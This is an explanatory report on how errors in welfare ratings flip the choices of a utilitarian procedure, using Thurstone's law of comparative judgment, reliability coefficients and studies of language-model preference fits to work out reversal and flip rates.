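# How errors in welfare ratings change which action a utilitarian procedure chooses

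## How does a utilitarian procedure turn ratings into a choice, and where does error enter?

Act utilitarianism is the moral theory that an act is right when nothing else the agent could have done would have produced more overall well-being, and wrong otherwise. Jeremy Bentham gave it a classic statement in 1789. According to *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014), a world's overall well-being is the sum of the well-being of every being capable of it, near or far, now or in the remote future. An act's other features, such as being a crime or a breach of loyalty, matter only through their effect on that sum.

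Eggleston suggests picturing the theory as a ranking of the worlds that the agent's available acts would lead to, ordered by the welfare they contain. If one world comes first, the agent must do the act that leads to it. If several tie for first, any of the acts that lead to them is right. The ranking covers only the available acts, so an agent can act rightly in a miserable situation by choosing the least bad option.

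*Consequentialism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose an act. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the obvious procedure for an act utilitarian, which is to calculate the expected value of each alternative and choose the act with the highest. Most utilitarians, including Bentham, have not recommended this for everyday use. A common reason is that people who try it are likely to miscalculate badly enough to do harm. This objection depends on the size of the errors, so it may apply to some estimators and kinds of choice but not others.

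Written out, the procedure is short. For an action a, let pₖ be the probability of outcome k, and let uᵢₖ be the welfare of person i if that outcome occurs. The total for the action is

V(a) = Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ · uᵢₖ

and the procedure picks the action with the highest V. In practice nobody has the real values of u and p. Someone, or some program, supplies estimates. A *welfare rating* is such an estimate: a number given to an action, or to its effect on one person, for the welfare it would produce. The *true welfare* is the value the rating is meant to estimate.

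### JEREMY

An early computer program ran the procedure almost exactly as stated. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe JEREMY, an advisor built on the hedonistic version of the theory, in which welfare is pleasure minus displeasure. The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, then makes two rough estimates. One is how pleasant the effect would be, on five levels:

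- very pleasurable (2)
- somewhat pleasurable (1)
- neither pleasurable nor displeasurable (0)
- somewhat displeasurable (−1)
- very displeasurable (−2)

The user also rates how likely the effect is: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The user enters both ratings for each person and each action. JEREMY multiplies the effect's level by its likelihood, adds the products for all the people an action affects, and displays the action with the highest total. If actions tie for the highest total, it displays them all, since they are equally correct under the theory.

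In a made-up example, a user rates the first of two actions as very pleasurable for Ann (somewhat likely) and somewhat displeasurable for Ben (very likely). Its total is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. The second action is somewhat pleasurable for Ann (somewhat likely) and doesn't affect Ben, so its total is 0.5 and JEREMY recommends it. If the user instead rates Ben's displeasure as "somewhat likely", the first action's total rises to 0.5 and the two tie. If the user rates it as "not very likely", the first action scores 0.8 and wins. Changing one likelihood rating by two steps reverses the recommendation, and a user's rating could easily vary by that much from one day to the next.

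Anderson and colleagues argued that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person and perhaps better, because it does the arithmetic strictly, can be impartial, and can go through all the possible actions. They attached a condition, which is that the machine has the same data a person would need. The condition carries most of the weight here. A program removes mistakes in the adding up and leaves every mistake in the estimates where it was. (The team went on to drop the theory for another reason: it can permit killing one person to save five. That is an objection to the rule itself. Errors in the ratings are a problem even for someone who accepts the rule without reservation.)

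Later procedures used learned scores instead of typed-in ones. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues trained language models to output one number for how pleasant a described scenario is, using pairs of scenarios that people had ranked. More recently, researchers have asked general-purpose language models for a number. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues had four models predict the life satisfaction of survey respondents in 64 countries from facts such as their income, health and country of residence.

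### Outcome risk, noise and bias

An action can turn out badly even when every rating was correct. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, reasonably expecting it to help, but the bus crashes in a freak accident, killing the teenager. With invented values of 20 for a safe arrival and −10,000 for a fatal crash, and a one in 100,000 chance of a crash, the expected value of buying the ticket is 20 × 0.99999 − 10,000 × 0.00001, or about 19.9. A rating of 19.9 is correct despite the crash, because it already gives that possibility its proper weight. This is *outcome risk*, and a procedure that maximises expected welfare has dealt with it as well as it can in advance.

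A procedure that runs before the bus leaves can choose only by expected welfare, so where outcomes are uncertain, "true welfare" here means expected welfare. Utilitarians who judge acts by their actual consequences can still call Alice's act wrong, though blameless.

The expectation also depends on whose probabilities are used. In another case from the same entry, a boy called Don feeds his sister rotten meat without knowing that rotten meat makes people ill. A favourable rating of the meal is badly mistaken under the objective probabilities, but it may be accurate given what Don could have known. Either set of probabilities can serve as the target when studying errors, provided the same one is used throughout. A probability that differs from the target is an error in the rating, just as a wrong estimate of pleasure is.

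Errors proper come in two kinds, and the science of measurement has standard definitions for them. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, or JCGM, which publishes the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. Its reference point is the average that an infinite number of repeats would give, so its own average is generally taken to be zero. Whatever error remains in that infinite average is systematic. For a welfare rating this gives

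rating = true welfare + bias + noise

where *bias* stays the same when the rating is repeated, and *rating noise* changes from one occasion to the next and averages to zero.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book, illustrate the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots cluster tightly but well away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots scatter widely around it. They use "noise" for any unwanted scatter in judgments of the same thing, including scatter between different people, so their workplace examples may not all count as noise in this report's sense. One that does is the finding that when software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their two figures differed by 71% on average. In a study of asylum cases randomly assigned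 to judges, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. A judge's severity is a bias in a procedure that always uses that judge, because it remains when the procedure is repeated, but it is part of the noise in a procedure that draws a new judge each time. Whether an error is bias or noise therefore depends on what changes between runs, and anyone who reports a figure for noise has to say what that was.

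The life-satisfaction predictions are clearly biased. With income, health, education and employment held constant, people's reported satisfaction varied across countries from 2.1 points below the United States level to 1.0 point above it. The models were given each person's country, yet they mostly predicted country effects within half a point of the United States level. They predicted effects near or below that level for Mexico, Colombia and Peru, where people report being more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest. The models also predicted nearly the same benefit from income in poorer and richer countries, while in the survey, satisfaction rose markedly more with income in the poorer countries. A procedure that relied on such ratings would tend to undervalue raising incomes in poor countries, and repeating the procedure would not correct the error.

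Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared predictions with survey answers about whole lives, so applying their result to the effects of particular actions takes an extra inference. The four models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones. The models' average errors, which ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, do not measure rating noise. An ordinary regression fitted to the same survey was off by 1.37 points on average, because people with the same income, health and country still differ in how satisfied they are.

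Bias can also come from what a procedure leaves out. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which formally treats moral theories as ways of using limited computation, writes the utilitarian objective as a sum over time steps up to a fixed horizon. It describes the utilitarian strategy as covering as many affected beings as the available computation allows, but tracing their interactions less deeply. If the horizon and the list of beings stay fixed, every run leaves out welfare after the horizon and the welfare of any being not on the list.

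### Margin, reversal and flip

Suppose a town council can afford either a clinic extension or a night bus. The true welfare of the clinic is 52 and that of the bus is 50, in some common unit. The *margin*, Δ, is the true welfare of the best action minus that of the action it is compared with, so here Δ = 2. With error-free ratings, the procedure would choose the clinic. Now suppose the procedure runs four times with noisy ratings.

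| Run | Rating of clinic | Rating of bus | Choice | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 49 | clinic | no |
| 2 | 51 | 52 | bus | yes |
| 3 | 50 | 53 | bus | yes |
| 4 | 54 | 46 | clinic | no |

The clinic's ratings average 52 and the bus's average 50, so there is no bias in the table. Noise alone makes the council choose the wrong action in runs 2 and 3. Each of these choices is a *decision reversal*, which occurs when the procedure chooses a different action from the one it would choose with error-free ratings. A *run-to-run flip* occurs when two runs of the same procedure on the same case choose different actions, as runs 1 and 2 do. Runs 2 and 3 are both wrong, but there is no flip between them because they choose the same action.

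With two actions and a margin above zero, every flip contains exactly one reversal, because one of the two runs must have picked the worse action. But reversals can also occur without flips, when a procedure makes the same mistake in every run. For example, adding a bias of 10 points to every rating of the bus makes the bus win all four runs, which eliminates the flips but makes every choice a reversal.

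If each run independently has probability q of a reversal, then two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is the flip rate. The flip rate is therefore 18% whether the procedure errs in 10% of runs or in 90%. Choosing between these two error rates requires some reason beyond the flip rate to think the bias is small relative to the margin.

If the true margin is exactly zero, both actions are right and neither choice is a reversal. JEREMY's coarse scale produces ties fairly often, and the program reports them. On a fine scale with noisy ratings, two equally good actions will almost never get equal ratings. The procedure's choice between them will vary with the noise, but welfare will be the same either way.

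### What if there is no true welfare value?

The concepts of reversal and margin both depend on the substantial assumption that welfare has a true value for ratings to estimate. Act utilitarians disagree about what well-being is, and a rating of pleasure estimates a different quantity from a rating of satisfied desires. Adding up welfare across people also requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. If Jones would enjoy an action and Smith would suffer from it, the sum depends on whose feeling is stronger, and asking each what they would choose does not settle that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, utilitarians have proposed many solutions to this problem, critics have objected to each, and the debate continues.

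Physical measurement has a similar difficulty. The note to JCGM's entry on *true quantity value* describes three approaches. In the first, a quantity has a single true value, which is unknowable in practice. In the second, the definition of a quantity is never complete, so a set of true values fits it. The third does not use true values and relies only on whether measurement results are compatible with one another.

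Under the second attitude, errors in welfare ratings can still cause reversals. If the clinic beats the bus on every acceptable way of defining and comparing welfare, choosing the bus is a reversal, even though the size of the margin depends on which way is used. If the clinic wins on some of these ways and the bus on others, there is no fact about which is better, and so no possible reversal, until someone picks one.

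Someone who takes the third attitude and rejects true welfare altogether loses more, but can still measure how much a procedure's choices vary. Kahneman and colleagues point out that a person looking at the back of a target can see how widely the shots scatter without seeing the bull's-eye. Similarly, an observer can rerun a procedure and count how often the choice changes, or compare a single run with the choice that the average of many runs would give. In the council's case, the observer could report that four runs split evenly between the clinic and the bus, but would have no grounds for calling either choice a reversal.

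## With two actions, how much error can the choice tolerate?

Take the town council again, with its margin of 2 points between the clinic and the night bus. Call the better action A and the other B, and write each rating as the true welfare plus an error ε. The procedure looks only at which rating is higher, so what matters is the estimated difference:

rating of A − rating of B = Δ + (ε_A − ε_B)

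The choice reverses when this number is below zero, that is, when ε_A − ε_B is below −Δ. For the council, the errors must raise the bus's rating relative to the clinic's by more than 2 points. It makes no difference whether the clinic's rating is too low, the bus's is too high, or each is off by a little more than 1 in those directions.

The *difference noise*, σ_D, is the standard deviation of ε_A − ε_B, or roughly the typical size of the error in the estimated difference. Assume for now that there is no bias and that this error follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Dividing the error by σ_D turns it into a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reversal then requires that variable to fall below −Δ/σ_D. So

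chance of a reversal = Φ(−Δ/σ_D)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The *margin-to-noise ratio* Δ/σ_D is the only thing that enters. Multiplying every rating by ten multiplies the margin and the noise alike, and leaves the chance where it was.

The chance of a reversal is 31% at a ratio of 0.5, 16% at 1, 2.3% at 2 and 0.1% at 3. In the council's four runs, the clinic's lead over the bus was 4, −1, −3 and 8 points, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 5. The ratio is therefore near 0.4 and the chance of a reversal near 34%, though four runs are far too few to estimate either figure well.

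Solving for σ_D gives the most noise that a choice can tolerate:

| Highest acceptable chance of reversal | Lowest Δ/σ_D | Highest σ_D | Highest σ_D for the council (Δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.78Δ | 1.56 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.61Δ | 1.22 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.43Δ | 0.86 |

Going from 10% to 1% takes less than a halving of the noise, because a normal distribution has very little in its tails.

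These limits apply to the difference between the two ratings. If the ratings have independent errors with the same standard deviation σ, their variances add, and σ_D is √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ. (An error that moves both ratings together cancels in the subtraction, so σ_D can be much smaller.) The 5% limit then allows each rating a standard deviation of 0.43Δ, which for the council is 0.86 points on ratings in the fifties. A rater that precise would look excellent on most tests, but here it would only just meet the limit. If the clinic were better by 20 points, a standard deviation of 8.6 would meet the same limit.

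A bias that affects both ratings equally cancels out. A bias of b points in favour of the worse action reduces the margin from Δ to Δ − b, so the chance of a reversal becomes Φ(−(Δ − b)/σ_D). With σ_D at 1.22, a bias of 1 point towards the bus raises the council's chance of a reversal from 5% to 21%. A bias of 3 points, which is more than the margin, raises it to 79%. Reducing the noise then makes a reversal more likely, and at half the noise the chance is 95%.

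The formula also starts from the true margin, which is unknown when the procedure is used. It gives the share of wrong choices over many runs of one case. If a single run puts the clinic 3 points ahead, the chance that choosing it is wrong also depends on how common small true margins are among the cases where the procedure is used, which the formula doesn't include.

### When the error isn't normal

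A bound called Cantelli's inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the error. It requires only that the error averages to zero and has standard deviation σ_D:

chance of a reversal ≤ σ_D² / (σ_D² + Δ²)

To prove the bound, let v = Δ/σ_D, and let Z be the error in the difference divided by σ_D, with positive values favouring the worse action. The choice reverses only if Z exceeds v. The quantity ((1 + vZ)/(1 + v²))² is never negative and is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ v, so its average is at least the probability that Z ≥ v. Since Z has mean 0 and variance 1, that average is (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)² = 1/(1 + v²), which is the bound.

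Under this bound, keeping reversals to 5% requires σ_D to be at most 0.23Δ, well under half of what the normal formula allows. Knowing a little about the shape of the error distribution allows a larger σ_D, though still less than the normal formula does. The limits below follow from bounds collected and proved in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022).

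| Known shape of the error in the difference | Highest σ_D for 10% | For 5% | For 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.78Δ | 0.61Δ | 0.43Δ |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 0.67Δ | 0.47Δ | 0.21Δ |
| Single peak | 0.54Δ | 0.36Δ | 0.15Δ |
| Symmetric | 0.45Δ | 0.32Δ | 0.14Δ |
| Nothing beyond an average of zero | 0.33Δ | 0.23Δ | 0.10Δ |

Ion and colleagues also give the one distribution that reaches Cantelli's bound. Under it, with the council's σ_D at 0.46, the procedure overstates the clinic's lead by about 0.1 points in 19 runs out of 20, and in the remaining run an error of 2 points wipes out the lead. A careful rater who occasionally blunders, for example by misreading which way an effect goes, would produce errors like these. A small standard deviation gives little protection against such blunders, and the gap between the rows of the table is widest at 1%, where rare blunders matter most.

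It is often fair to assume that the difference between the two errors, ε_A − ε_B, is symmetric around zero, even when the errors in single ratings are lopsided. If the two errors are independent and have the same distribution, whatever its shape, the difference is as likely to be +3 as −3. The difference can still be lopsided when the two actions are prone to different kinds of error, for example because one is familiar and the other is a gamble on something new.

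Asymmetric noise can make the procedure choose the worse action most of the time, even if the noise averages zero. Suppose the error in the council's difference is −3 points in nine runs out of ten and +27 in the tenth. The error averages zero, so it counts as noise rather than bias, yet the bus wins 90% of the time. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-valued error to show that noise with an average of zero is compatible with any frequency of choice. It also shows that under symmetric noise the truly better option always gets at least half of the choices.

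### Slips on a coarse scale

JEREMY, the advisor program by Anderson and colleagues, has so few rating levels that we can work through its errors by hand. In the earlier example, the action that pleased Ann and displeased Ben had a total of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. Doing nothing affects nobody and scores 0, so the action's margin over doing nothing is 0.2 if the user's entries are correct.

Moving a pleasure rating by one level changes the total by the likelihood attached to it, which is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The change is 0.5 for Ann and 0.8 for Ben. Both are larger than the margin, so rating either person one level too low makes JEREMY recommend doing nothing. If the only error is entering "somewhat pleasurable" for Ann, the total drops to −0.3. If the only error is entering "very displeasurable" for Ben, it drops to −0.6.

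The choice would reverse in 26% of runs if the user entered the right likelihoods, got each pleasure level right four times in five, and otherwise missed by one level. Ann's effect is at the top of the scale, so her rating can only be wrong by being too low. Ben's is equally likely to be too high or too low. The choice reverses when Ann's rating is too low (20% of runs), unless Ben's is too high (2%), which leaves 18%. It also reverses when Ann's is right and Ben's is too low (8%).

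The normal formula is inaccurate here. Because Ann's rating can only fall, her errors don't average to zero, and the first action's average lead over doing nothing is 0.1 instead of 0.2. With noise of 0.41 in the difference, the formula gives a 40% chance of reversal. Counting the cases is safer on a scale with five levels.

Now take an action that is very pleasurable and somewhat likely for both Ann and Ben. Its total is 2.0, so it beats doing nothing by ten times the earlier margin of 0.2. Even if all four entries slip one step down, so that each person's effect becomes somewhat pleasurable and not very likely, the total is 2 × (1 × 0.2) = 0.4, and JEREMY still recommends the action. A user with the same habits reverses the choice in about a quarter of runs when the margin is 0.2 and in none when it is 2.0.

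If each action's estimated total can be off by at most e, we can rule out some reversals without knowing the probabilities of different errors. In the worst case, the better action's total is too low by e and the other's is too high by e, so the estimated difference is at least Δ − 2e. A reversal is therefore impossible if Δ exceeds 2e, whether the errors come from bias or noise and however they are related. Similarly, if one action's estimated total is more than 2e above the other's, that action is the better one.

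The council can rule out reversals only if each total is off by less than 1 point. If it accepts a 5% chance of a reversal, and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −e and e, then e can be as high as 1.46. For many raters, the only certain limit on the error is the length of the scale, which is too large to be useful. A rating on a scale from 0 to 100, for example, could be off by as much as 100 points.

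### Reversal rates and flip rates

An observer who reruns a procedure can see flips, where two runs choose different actions, but not reversals. If each run independently has a reversal chance of p, the flip rate is 2p(1 − p), which is nearly double p when p is small. A reversal chance of 1% gives a flip rate of about 2%, and 5% gives 9.5%. The two rates are equal only at 0% and 50%.

Some published "flip rates" estimate p, and others estimate 2p(1 − p). *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times and counted the share of runs that went against the majority verdict, which estimates p if the majority verdict is right. The average was 13.6%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had each model judge the same comparisons ten times and counted the share of pairs of runs that disagreed, which estimates 2p(1 − p). That share was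 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 500 prompts called Arena-Hard. Comparing the two figures without converting them to the same measure understates the difference.

Yagubyan reads the 13.6% as meaning that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun. For a single question with that minority share, the chance that two runs disagree is in fact 23.5%, or nearly one in four. Averages over many questions are harder to convert, because 2p(1 − p) isn't a straight line. With only two possible verdicts, an average minority share of 13.6% is compatible with any average flip rate between 13.6% and 23.5%. The low end would require every question to be either perfectly stable or an even split, and the high end would require all questions to be equally unstable. In the same way, Ayyagari's 4.9% corresponds to an average minority share somewhere between 2.5% and 4.9%. (It also includes changes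 between a win and a tie, which a procedure that has to pick one action would settle in some other way.)

For a single case, the reversal chance can also be calculated from the flip rate f, as p = (1 − √(1 − 2f))/2, provided that the better action wins most of the runs. A flip rate of 18%, for example, means a reversal chance of 10%. With normal noise and no bias, the margin is then 1.28 times σ_D, so the flip rate can be used to estimate how far apart the two actions are relative to the noise.

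### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

This idea is about a century old. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to place things such as handwriting samples on a scale of excellence, using only people's judgments of which of two was better. He noticed that an observer who compares the same pair repeatedly doesn't always give the same answer. He supposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression that varies around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. If S₁ and S₂ are the typical values and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of the impressions, then

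S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where r is the correlation between the two deviations when the observer makes the comparison, and x₁₂ is the number for which Φ(x₁₂) equals the proportion of judgments in favour of the first specimen. The square root is σ_D, and S₁ − S₂ plays the part of the margin, so x₁₂ is the margin-to-noise ratio. Thurstone's law is the reversal formula solved for the margin. In a later paper, *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he described the law as relating the separation between two things to the probability of telling them apart correctly on a single occasion.

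He also saw that the separation alone does not determine that probability. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, specimen B is better than A by one unit and C is better than B by one and a half, but the impressions become more variable from A to B to C in the same proportion. Observers would prefer B to A in 71% of judgments, and C to B equally often.

Thurstone defined his scale as the spacing that makes impressions normally distributed, rather than assuming they were normal on an existing scale. A procedure that adds up welfare can't do this, because stretching the scale to make the noise normal would change how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. If such a procedure treats the noise in welfare ratings as normal, it is making an assumption that could be false.

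The other is the correlation r. Thurstone noted that an observer in a generous mood will rate both specimens a little too high, which makes r positive and shrinks σ_D. He also described a contrast effect, in which seeing one fine specimen can make the other look worse. This makes r negative and enlarges σ_D. The council's four runs look like contrast, since the bus's rating was low whenever the clinic's was high. Treating the two sets of errors as independent would put σ_D at about 3.7, but calculating it directly from the differences gives 5.

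Choices alone can't determine a separate r for each pair. Every new pair adds one observed proportion and one unknown correlation, so the unknowns always outnumber the observations. Thurstone therefore listed simplified versions of the law, called Cases. Case I uses a single r for all pairs and needs at least five specimens to solve. Case III sets r to zero. Case V also gives every specimen the same standard deviation, and Thurstone recommended it only for rather coarse scaling.

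The closely related Bradley–Terry model, which *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes, replaces the normal curve with the logistic one. The logistic curve has slightly heavier tails, but the tolerances are nearly the same, at 0.83Δ, 0.62Δ and 0.39Δ for reversal chances of 10%, 5% and 1%. The choice between these two standard models matters much less than whether the rater sometimes blunders.

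### Fitting the law to a language model's choices

Researchers now apply Thurstone's model to language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. For most experiments they put each question ten times, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers, and they presented each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome o a mean μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), and adjusted these until the formula

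P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

matched the observed choices as well as possible. This is Case III. Since 500 outcomes make nearly 125,000 pairs, the team asked about only some of them. It began with a random selection and then concentrated on pairs whose fitted means were close together, where the answers are most informative. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

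The fitted means describe what a model tends to choose. They need not match anyone's true welfare, so a bias that the model has in every run becomes part of μ. The variances are harder to interpret because the formula treats the utilities of x and y as independent. Suppose that two ratings each have a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.96. Their difference has a variance of 2 × 25 × (1 − 0.96) = 2. Two independent ratings with a standard deviation of 1 have a difference with the same variance, so the resulting choices would look the same. Fitting with the independence assumption gives a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. That is harmless for predicting this choice, but in the first case it is five times too small as an estimate of how much a single rating varies between runs. It can also mislead about other pairs if some outcomes share more of their error than others, because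 a single variance per outcome cannot represent shared error.

Averaging over both orders raises a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that even leading models sometimes answer "A" (or "B") whichever outcome is in that position. Averaging over the two orders counts this as a 50–50 choice. They argue that models express indifference this way when they have to pick, and in support they show that averaging makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices markedly better. But a procedure that always lists the clinic first would get the same answer every time in such a case, so what looks like noise in the fit would act as a bias in the procedure.

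Later work has reused the method widely. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) showed a model all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that each of its 28 fits predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets every standard deviation to 1, as in Thurstone's coarse Case V. However, predicting the winner in most pairs is a weak test, because pairs with wide margins are easy to predict under almost any assumption about noise.

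A harder test contradicted the assumption that each item has one score and all items have the same independent noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models make repeated choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. Under that assumption, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The observed choices broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed. Chawla and colleagues name correlated noise as one possible explanation, but pursue another, that a model's choices mix several rankings.

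Their test doesn't bear directly on *Utility Engineering*, which lets the noise differ between outcomes, because unequal noise alone can break the rule. One of their examples is a bigger problem for the paper. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly picked the old woman over the athlete. No version of Thurstone's formula can produce this circle of preferences, because with normal errors the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the variances and correlations are. However, *Utility Engineering* found that such circles became rare as models grew, falling below 1% of sampled triples for the largest tested.

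These fits use direct choices, whereas a procedure that adds up welfare collects a number for each action and then compares the numbers. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect choices and ratings to be equally noisy. In their data on people choosing between gambles, choices would be noisier than ratings if the underlying preferences were stable. A σ_D fitted to a model's choices may therefore be too high or too low for a procedure that subtracts one rating from another, so whoever runs such a procedure needs to measure σ_D on the ratings.

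## Why is a high reliability coefficient not enough?

Research on measurement has mostly concentrated on a different number from σ_D. The *reliability coefficient* is the share of the variance in a set of ratings that comes from true differences between the things rated:

R = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A reliability coefficient runs from 0, where the ratings are all noise, to 1, where they contain none. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, list several expressions for it that are equal under standard assumptions. The oldest and most practical is the correlation between two sets of ratings of the same things, made under comparable conditions. In reliability theory, a "true score" is the average rating over endless repeats, so it includes any bias and is not the same as true welfare.

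When several raters score the same things, researchers often estimate the coefficient as an intraclass correlation, which splits the variance of the ratings into parts due to the things rated, the raters, and leftover error. *Intraclass correlations* (1979) gives guidelines for choosing among six forms. Koo and Li count ten in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (2016), and ask researchers to state which one they used.

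The form of the intraclass correlation matters because a rater's harshness counts as error in some forms but not in others. Suppose one rater gives three of the town council's proposals 52, 50 and 46, and a harsher rater gives them 42, 40 and 36. The correlation is 0.16 if harshness counts as error and 1 if it doesn't. Both raters put the proposals in the same order, so the council could rely on either rater despite the 0.16. It would go wrong only if it mixed their ratings, for example by comparing the harsher rater's 42 for the clinic with the other rater's 50 for the bus.

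The coefficient also depends on what may change between repeats. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) uses an invented writing test in which each person writes on three essay prompts and two raters mark the essays. The same data give a coefficient of 0.74 if a repeat would use new prompts and new raters, but 0.88 if it would change only the raters, because how well the prompts suit a person then counts as part of the true score. Similarly, rerunning a language model with one fixed wording of the question will tend to give a higher coefficient than varying the wording.

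### Where 0.70 comes from

Many researchers call a measure reliable enough if its coefficient reaches 0.70, and cite a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally to support this cutoff. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, searched 11 journals for citations of the book between 2000 and 2004. They found 90, and 40 of these were for the 0.70 cutoff.

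Nunnally had tied the required reliability to how a measure is used. A coefficient of 0.70 was enough in the early stages of research, where using modestly reliable instruments saves time and energy. The standard was 0.80 for basic research, which involves correlations and differences between group averages. For important decisions that depend on a specific score, the minimum was 0.90 and the desirable standard was 0.95. Only 4 of the 40 citations concerned early-stage research or the development of a new scale.

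Nunnally worried about how much error remains in ratings used to make decisions. The standard deviation of the errors equals the standard deviation of the ratings times √(1 − R), where R is the reliability coefficient. When R is 0.90, the standard deviation of the errors is still 32% of that of the ratings, and when R is 0.70, it is 55%.

Nunnally's strictest standard, a reliability of 0.95, applies to a procedure that chooses the action with the highest total. But even this standard only limits the error relative to the spread of the whole set of ratings, and the ratings of two actions can differ by much less than that spread.

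### One coefficient, easy and hard choices

Suppose σ_D is 1 for every pair of actions in a set. A pair with a margin of 3 reverses in 0.1% of runs, and a pair with a margin of 0.1 reverses in 46%. Both pairs come from the same ratings, with the same reliability coefficient.

The coefficient can also change without changing the risk of a wrong choice. Suppose the council has five proposals with true welfare of 52 (the clinic), 50 (the bus), 48, 46 and 44, and each rating has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. The true values have a variance of 8 and the noise has a variance of 9, so R is 8/17, or 0.47. Adding a sixth proposal with a true welfare of −50 raises the variance of the true values to about 1,341 and R to 0.99, but the chance that the bus outscores the clinic stays at 32%.

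Lee and Harris point out that reliability coefficients vary with the group tested, while the standard error of measurement (the standard deviation of the errors) varies relatively little. For the council, this means a coefficient from a broad test set will usually overstate reliability on a shortlist from which someone has already removed the bad options.

The coefficient can give an *average* reversal rate if we know how the true differences are distributed. For each of many pairs of actions, let D be the true welfare of the first action minus that of the second, and let d be the estimated difference. Suppose D is normal with mean zero, the errors are normal and independent of D, and d has reliability R. The procedure errs when D and d have opposite signs, and the correlation between them is √R.

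To find how often that happens, draw two lines through the origin of a plane at an angle θ, with cos θ = √R. Pick a random point from a round normal cloud centred on the origin. Its positions along the two lines behave exactly like D and d, after rescaling. They have opposite signs only if the point falls in one of two wedges, each of angle θ, and the point is equally likely to lie in any direction. The chance is therefore 2θ/2π, which gives

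average reversal rate = arccos(√R)/π

The estimated differences from two runs of the procedure correlate at R instead of √R, so by the same argument the runs' average flip rate is arccos(R)/π.

| Reliability of the differences | Standard deviation of true differences / σ_D | Average reversal rate | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 18% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 10% | 14% |
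| 0.95 | 4.4 | 7% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 3% | 5% |

With a reliability of 0.90, the procedure still chooses the wrong action one time in ten on average. Reducing that error rate to 5% requires a reliability of 0.976, and reducing it to 1% requires 0.999.

Few actual choices match these averages. At a reliability of 0.90, about 26% of pairs have a margin smaller than σ_D. These pairs reverse 32% of the time and account for 81% of all reversals, while the other pairs reverse less than 3% of the time. A procedure will therefore do much worse than the averages in the table if most of its choices are close, and better if most are obvious.

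### Differences are less reliable than ratings

The R in the table is the reliability of differences, but published coefficients usually describe single ratings. These two reliabilities are equal if the actions in each pair are unrelated draws from one set and their errors are independent. Real alternatives are usually related. For example, a council might choose between two park bench designs one week and two flood defences the next. Both benches would get low ratings and both flood defences high ones, so the two ratings in a pair rise and fall together across cases.

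Suppose each rating has reliability R and variance s², the two ratings correlate at r across cases, and their errors are independent. The observed difference then has a variance of 2s²(1 − r). The independent errors contribute nothing to the correlation, so the true difference has a variance of 2s²(R − r). Dividing the second by the first gives the reliability of the difference:

R_D = (R − r)/(1 − r)

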